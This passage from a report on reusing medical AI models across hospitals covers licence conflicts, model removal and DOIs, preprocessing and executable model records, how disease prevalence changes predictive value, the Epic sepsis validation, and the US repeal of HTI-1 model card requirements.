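The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a conflict. Laufer's 15% includes harmless changes, since a different licence is not necessarily a violation. The 52% is the broadest measure because it counts missing licences and treats MIT and Apache 2.0, both permissive, as incompatible. Developers' confirmations are better evidence of real problems. The team reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 by the time of writing. Two language models with conflicts had more than 107 million and 5 million downloads.

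The 35.5% comes mostly from applications that use a model with an AI-specific licence but are themselves released under a permissive licence. The figure drops to 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover AI-specific licences. The true figure is probably between the two. Many applications on GitHub contain only code that downloads a model at runtime, so their developers may not be distributing the model.

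Jewitt and colleagues also found that a different licence on the later item would remove 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. For 14.2% of the conflicts between datasets and models, no licence would satisfy all the terms, much as in the chain above.

Licence restrictions may become more important. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with fully open licences were losing share of downloads to models with acceptable-use policies. Laufer and colleagues found that licences became more permissive from parent model to child. These findings suggest that more base models come with conditions and that many people who build on them drop those conditions.

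#### A label without the licence

Even a model with the correct licence label can lack the licence text and copyright notices that permissive licences require people to pass on. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), checked for these in 4,077 models with permissive labels. The full licence text was missing from 95.8% of them. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub.

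Notices also get lost along the chain from dataset to model to application. Among models trained on datasets with complete documents, 27.59% kept the dataset's notice, while only 5.75% of applications using models with complete documents kept the model's notice.

Jewitt and colleagues argue that without these documents a reuser may have no valid permission and could be sued. The risk seems remote when a developer has chosen "Apache 2.0" from a menu, since the licence text is public and the developer's intention is clear. The missing copyright notice is more serious for B, because without it B may not know who granted the permission or whether that person had the right to grant it.

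### After a platform removes a model

Hospital A might withdraw its classifier because of a fault or a patient's objection, or the platform might remove it. On Hugging Face, an author who has registered a DOI has to ask the site's support staff to delete or rename the model. This slows deletion but doesn't prevent it. In the site's forum thread *Delete a repository with DOI*, nioni asked for help after creating a DOI by accident, and a reply confirmed that staff can remove such a repository by hand.

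The DOI survives, because DOIs cannot be deleted, according to DataCite's *DOI Persistence*. SciLifeLab notes that the DOI's description also stays in a global registry. B could still look up the classifier's name and who made it, but the registry does not store the weights.

Commercial catalogues may keep even less information. Hugging Face runs one for Dell customers and removes outdated models that nobody has used for several months. The catalogue's list of removed models gives only their names and removal dates. Ten entries are dated 5 October 2025, including the one for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

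Research archives are designed for longer storage. Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives each published version its own DOI, and authors normally add a new version instead of replacing the old files. A hospital that cited version 1 can still find it after version 2 appears. Zenodo limits the size of deposits, which matters for large language models but hardly for a chest X-ray classifier. A could use Zenodo for the fixed versions and Hugging Face for everyday downloads, but neither guarantees permanent access, and Zenodo can withdraw files for legal or other reasons.

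*FAIR Digital Objects for the Realization of Globally Aligned Data Spaces* (Blumenröhr, Ost and colleagues, 2024) describes a small record that remains after the object itself is gone. The record has a persistent identifier and must include the object's type, location, creation date, licence and checksum. The checksum would be the most useful part for B after a removal. If another hospital still had a copy of A's weights, B could compare the copy's checksum with the recorded one to establish whether it was the same file. B would still need a licence that allowed the other hospital to share it.

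## Running and checking a model at a second institution

Suppose Hospital B can identify the version of the invented pneumonia classifier it wants and accept the licence. It still has to get the classifier running on its own computers and find out how well it works on its own patients. The table lists the jobs in order, with the model card sections and FAIR4ML 0.0.1 properties that help.

| Job at Hospital B | What helps | What is missing |
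|---|---|---|
| Get the files | `distribution`, `conditionsOfAccess`, a checksum | Who decides on requests for access |
| Rebuild the software | `softwareRequirements`, `operatingSystem`, `buildInstructions` | Exact versions of every library, unless A lists them |
| Prepare images as A did | The card's data sections, `usageInstructions` | A field for input format or preprocessing |
| Reproduce a known result | Example code on the card | A sample image and the score it should get |
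| Test on local patients | The card's factors, metrics and results by group | How common pneumonia was in A's test, and how A decided who had it |
| Choose a threshold | The card's metrics section | A property for the threshold, and results at other thresholds |
| Monitor the classifier | `maintainer`, `issueTracker` | A way for A to warn users about a fault |

### From the files to a first score

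`softwareRequirements` might contain only "Python, PyTorch". If B's staff install the newest versions, the classifier may run but give slightly different scores, because image libraries can differ in how they shrink the same X-ray. A can prevent this by listing exact versions or by publishing a container with all the software inside.

Preprocessing mistakes are worse because they often cause no error message. Suppose A's X-rays store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 4,095. A's code divides each number by 4,095, subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.25, so every pixel ends up between −2 and 2. B's programmer is used to ordinary photographs, which go from 0 to 255, and divides by 255 instead. A mid-grey pixel then comes out very differently:

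- A's method: (2,048 / 4,095 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 0.0
- B's method: (2,048 / 255 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 30.1

The classifier's training data contained no values above 2. It will still return a score between 0 and 1 for higher values, and nobody at B can tell from the score that it is meaningless. DICOM files can cause another error, because low pixel values mean black in some files and white in others. A program that ignores the label for this may give the classifier an inverted image.

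In a FAIR4ML 0.0.1 record, A could explain the right preprocessing only as text in `usageInstructions`, and B's programmer would have to read it.

### Records that software can run

The BioImage Model Zoo, a public collection of models for analysing microscope images, solves much of this problem. Each model comes with a YAML file that describes its inputs and outputs and names the preprocessing steps in a form that software can carry out. The record also includes a test input and the output that the model should produce from it. For Hospital A's classifier, the central part could look roughly like this:

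```
inputs:
- id: xray
  preprocessing:
  - id: scale_linear
    kwargs: {gain: 0.000244}
  - id: fixed_zero_mean_unit_variance
    kwargs: {mean: 0.5, std: 0.25}
  test_tensor: {source: test-image.npy}
outputs:
- id: pneumonia_score
  test_tensor: {source: test-score.npy}
```

The first preprocessing step multiplies each pixel by 0.000244 (1/4,095), and the next subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A program at B reads the file, prepares the test image, runs the classifier and compares the result with the stored score. It allows a small tolerance because processors round numbers differently. If A and B both get 0.62, the weights, software and preprocessing probably all work. If B gets 0.31 instead, B learns that something is wrong before using the model on patients.

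The test image can be a drawing or random noise instead of a patient's X-ray, since the test only checks that two computers do the same arithmetic. It should produce a score near the middle of the scale, though, because an image that scores 0.999 may still score 0.999 after a preprocessing mistake.

A classifier that misses every case of pneumonia could still pass this test. The test also starts with a file that A chose, so it won't reveal that B's X-ray machines sharpen images before saving them.

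The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, describes its neuroscience data with a metadata schema called aind-data-schema. The schema's *Model* extends it to trained models and requires code for running them. FAIR4ML and MLDCAT-AP do not require this code.

| | FAIR4ML 0.0.1 | BioImage Model Zoo | Allen Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input format | Free text only | Separate fields | Optional, among the architecture parameters |
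| Preprocessing | Free text only | Named steps with settings | No field of its own, but the example code can include it |
| Code for running the model | Optional instructions | Standard software runs it from the record | Mandatory example |
| Expected output | None | Included | None |

With the Allen Institute's schema, B could run the example but would have no stored output to compare with its own. The schema handles later results better, keeping evaluations in a list that users can add to as the model develops. Each entry records the people responsible, the code, the dates and the metrics.

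Recording some conditions requires vocabulary specific to a field. *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Hernández, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes such a vocabulary for models that predict the forces between atoms. These models learn from quantum-mechanical calculations, so users need to know how the developers did them. The example record gives the software, the approximation and an energy cutoff of 400 electronvolts in separate fields. It also separates the definition of a setting, with its unit, default and valid range, from the value used in one training run. A radiology equivalent could record the X-ray machines' tube voltage and image processing, so that a program at the second institution could detect a mismatch with its own machines.

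### Why A's results change at Hospital B

Even a perfect installation won't give B the same results as A. One reason is arithmetic. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% everywhere, and a specificity of 90%, which means that it correctly clears 90% of patients without pneumonia. B's doctors want to know something else, namely how likely a flagged patient is to have pneumonia. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

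P(pneumonia | flagged) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. The upper part of the fraction is the share of all patients who are correctly flagged, and the lower part is the share who are flagged at all. With a prevalence of 10%:

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

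With a prevalence of 2%:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 = 15.5%

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 patients. A's own test set had a prevalence of 20%, so the table also includes that prevalence.

| Of 1,000 patients (invented) | 20%, as in A's test | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 90 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 | 98 |
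| Flags that are right | 69% | 50% | 15.5% |
| All-clears that are wrong | 2.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

If B's prevalence is 2%, about five of every six flags will be false alarms, compared with fewer than one in three at A. The share is higher because B has many more healthy patients for each sick one, not because the classifier has become worse. The classifier's negative results are actually more reliable at B than at A. A's card could accurately report a false discovery rate of 31% and still mislead B unless it also gave the prevalence.

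The same score also corresponds to a different probability of pneumonia at B. Suppose that 70% of A's patients with a score of 0.7 have pneumonia. If sick patients' scores have the same distribution at both hospitals, and healthy patients' scores do too, only about 16% of B's patients with a score of 0.7 have pneumonia.

In reality, sensitivity and specificity also change. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, studied the same task as the invented classifier's with 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions. In three of five comparisons, a network did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside institution than on new ones from where it was trained. A network trained at two of the institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both and 0.815 at the third. (Guessing would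 give 0.5.)

The study also found a likely cause. A network could tell which institution an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. About a third of the X-rays from one of the two training institutions showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so a model could often guess the diagnosis by recognising the institution, which would not help at a third hospital.

### A tool already in use: the Epic sepsis model

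The best-known external validation of a hospital prediction tool tested a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, offered the model to its customers, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with the sepsis cases that occurred at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their data covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis developed in about 7% of the stays.

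| | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63, compared with the developer's 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Sensitivity, at an alert threshold of 6 | 33% |
| Specificity | 83% |
| Alerts that were right | 12% |
| Stays with an alert | 18% |

Low prevalence explains only part of this. Even with a sensitivity of 90%, just 27% of the alerts would have been right at Michigan's prevalence and specificity. Prevalence by itself doesn't affect the AUC, so the fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63 must have other causes, such as different patients or a different definition of sepsis.

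The study covers one hospital and an early version of the model. A letter from the California Department of Justice (2026) cites both the study and a 2022 news report that Epic had since overhauled the algorithm. The study's results are therefore poor evidence about the current version, but they show that hospitals can use a tool widely before outsiders publish a test of it.

### Testing locally and setting a threshold

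B can run the classifier for some weeks without showing anyone its scores, then compare them with the radiologists' findings. With a prevalence of 2%, B needs about 5,000 X-rays to get 100 with pneumonia. If the classifier finds 90 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 84% to 96%. That is enough for a first decision but not for comparing the four groups by sex and age. To get 100 cases in each group, B would need about 20,000 X-rays, which takes ten weeks at a hospital that does 100,000 a year.

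The card can help B decide what to look for. If A lists the type of X-ray machine as a factor it never tested, B should record the machine type for each image. B also has to know how A decided who had pneumonia. If A relied on one radiologist's opinion and B uses laboratory tests, the two sensitivities measure different things.

A local test can miss a poor choice of what to predict. California's letter describes a 2019 study of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm used high healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need. Black patients often had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A hospital that checked the predictions against its own patients' costs could have found them accurate and missed the problem.

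Once B has its own results, it can choose a threshold for its own work. Three options for 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have pneumonia, might look like this:

| Threshold (invented) | Pneumonias found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 190 | 1,960 | 9% |
| 0.5, A's choice | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
| 0.7 | 160 | 294 | 35% |

If radiologists read every image anyway, B might prefer 0.3, as long as the 2,150 images labeled urgent don't fill the queue and make the label pointless. If each flag meant waking a doctor, 0.7 would make more sense. A can't make this choice for B, but it could publish results at several thresholds. Even long model cards rarely include a threshold. B should also test its chosen threshold on patients whose data it didn't use to choose it.

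### Monitoring, and the AI Model Passport

At A's threshold, B should expect the classifier to flag about 11.6% of patients. If the share rises to 13% in winter, more pneumonia is a plausible reason, since doubling the prevalence to 4% would have that effect. Pneumonia alone would explain a jump to 20% only if prevalence reached 12.5%, so B should first check whether somebody has replaced an X-ray machine or updated the software. B can monitor the share of flagged patients every day because this requires no diagnoses. Measuring sensitivity takes longer because B has to wait for the radiologists' readings.

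A record of how often people overrule a tool is useful too. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on health AI, describes the WISeR pilot, in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the American public insurer, will pay for a treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and after human review 84% were approved, so reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. These figures are public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records.

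Some developers are trying to collect the necessary facts from the start. Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AI Model Passport*, present a machine-readable record that follows a medical model from its first data to its daily use. They built it in ProCAncer-I, a European project on prostate cancer, with a tool called AIPassport that gathers most of the metadata automatically. The passport covers five stages:

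- **Data collection**: the patient cases, and the clinical standards used to describe them.
- **Curation**: who cleaned and labelled the data. The paper notes that a radiologist's experience can affect the quality of the outlines drawn around organs and tumours, and therefore the model.
- **Preprocessing**: each transformation, with the tool, algorithm and parameters.
- **Training and validation**: the datasets, the settings and the results of the chosen model.
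- **Production**: the model's performance in use, with an alert when it falls below expectations.

The preprocessing stage would include the division by 4,095 that B needed at the start. The passport also gives each model a verifiable digital identity, so B could confirm that it is running the file the passport describes.

Kalokyri and colleagues argue that existing tools cover only parts of this. People have to write model cards afterwards, and programs such as MLflow mostly record experiments. Commercial platforms from Microsoft and Google do more, but use proprietary formats. The passport combines open tools and vocabularies, including Git for code and PROV for origins.

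By design, the passport stores training metadata only for the final model, because storing every run would take too much space. So B couldn't see whether A had tried two versions or 200, which affects how far to trust a validation score. The monitoring also compares a model's results with those from its development. At B, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 69% to 15.5% because of B's lower prevalence alone, and this would set off an alert on the first day unless B entered its own baseline.

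The team demonstrated the tool on a model that outlines tumours, with data from more than 14,300 patients, and several institutions use it. This is good evidence that a large project can collect such records as it goes along, but weaker evidence that an outside hospital can use them.

### What US rules ask of developers

For almost two years, the United States has had something close to a compulsory model card for hospital software. It comes from HTI-1, a 2023 rule written by ONC, the health technology office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). ONC certifies electronic health-record software, and according to HHS (2023), certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals.

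Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users 31 "source attributes". These include the tool's developer and funder, intended use and patients, known risks, training data, performance, and maintenance plans. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. The broad definition of a predictive tool, as quoted in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), covers algorithms that "derive relationships from training or example data", whatever their purpose or level of risk.

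This rule would not cover the free files on Hospital A's page. A company that built the classifier into certified record software would have to provide the attributes the rule requires. FAIR4ML 0.0.1 has no property for some of them, such as external validation results and a maintenance plan.

ONC proposed dropping these requirements in December 2025 and has now done so. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, confirms that the final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. ONC had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still abolished the model card requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends the duty to keep the attributes and risk management up to date.

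ONC gave four main reasons in its proposal:

- Most clinicians lack the time or training to use the attributes, and ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one.
- The savings and benefits it had predicted in 2023 had not appeared.
- The rule covered certified software but not other companies that sell AI to hospitals.
- Less paperwork would encourage innovation.

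According to the final rule, the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. The FDA would probably treat a classifier that reads X-rays as a medical device, but according to Nonalgorithmic, many prediction tools in health records fall outside FDA review.

Most commenters opposed the plan. *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (American Hospital Association, 2026) reports that hospitals used the information when they bought and installed tools, and that little else of the kind existed. California based its objection on an inquiry it began in 2022 into how hospitals use such tools. It found that many hospitals relied on the seller's word that a tool was unbiased and had little insight into how it worked. Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to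 Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that a group representing medical practices worried that its members would have to take on more of the evaluation and liability. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms.

The two sides were partly talking about different readers. ONC is probably right that a doctor on a night shift won't open a list of 31 attributes. The hospital's purchasing and safety staff are more likely to, and they need it only once, before anyone installs the tool. Neither side produced figures on how often people used the attributes, though the record systems' logs might have supplied them.

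California's evidence of demand is mixed. It cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents called transparency important. It is easy to agree with that, so the coalition's model cards in 36 health systems are better evidence. ONC could reply, though, that the cards show hospitals can get this information without a federal rule.

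The financial case is also hard to judge because the $1.55 billion saving is for the whole rule, not the model card alone. That figure is the present value of saving $108 million a year indefinitely.

From 28 December a hospital that wants the attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises putting all 31 into the purchase contract and requesting them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, while a small rural hospital may have to take what it is offered. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) suggested keeping the attributes and making them machine-readable. That would have let hospitals compare tools without reading every card and given a schema such as FAIR4ML many users.

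### What later users can't report back

After its local test, B has valuable information that A lacks about how the classifier performs on patients from outside A. None of the common schemas has an obvious place for B to record this. `evaluatedOn` is in A's record, which only A can edit. Even if A added B's dataset there, FAIR4ML 0.0.1 couldn't store the result.

The Allen Institute's list of evaluations comes closer, but somebody at the institute still has to add the entry. In Hernández and colleagues' design, a benchmark result is a separate object that points to the model it evaluates, so anybody can publish one without the developer's permission. B could publish its result this way, using A's DOI to identify the classifier. The record would need the classifier's revision, the number of patients, the prevalence, the threshold, and the sensitivity and specificity for each group. A catalogue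 would then have to collect such records and show them next to A's own.

B may have little reason to publish its results. Publishing takes staff time and mostly helps other hospitals, and a poor result may lead to awkward questions about patients B has already treated.

There is no proper place to record failures after release either. `issueTracker` links to a public page for software bugs, where B can't describe a patient's case. Suppose A discovers that a preprocessing mistake has lowered its classifier's sensitivity. A can correct the card and upload new weights, but it has no list of the hospitals that downloaded the old ones, so it can't contact them as a device maker would contact its customers. It has to hope they look at the page again. A field for known faults, with the affected revisions and the date, would let B's software check for new faults every night.

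B also needs someone to answer its questions about the classifier. `author` and `maintainer` can name a person or an organisation, but the scientist who trained the classifier may have left Hospital A, and a software maintainer can't judge whether a pattern of missed cases is dangerous. B needs a contact address for a role, such as A's head of radiology, that still works when someone else takes over the role, and some indication of how long A will support the classifier.

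The last gap concerns the privacy of the patients whose X-rays A used for training. Models sometimes memorise training examples, and an attacker with the weights may be able to work out whether a particular person's data were used. A can reduce the risk by adding noise during training, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat, or by releasing the weights only to hospitals that sign an agreement. A could also keep the weights and run the model on X-rays that B sends, but then B's patients' images leave their hospital.

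`conditionsOfAccess` can state the terms of such an agreement, but it has no place to record whether or how A tested the weights for leaks. The Data Privacy Vocabulary, which the AI Model Passport uses, has terms for types of personal data, purposes and privacy risks, but people mainly use them to describe datasets. If B fine-tunes the classifier on its own X-rays and wants to share the result, it will face the same decision about its own patients and will also need to know what A's patients agreed to.
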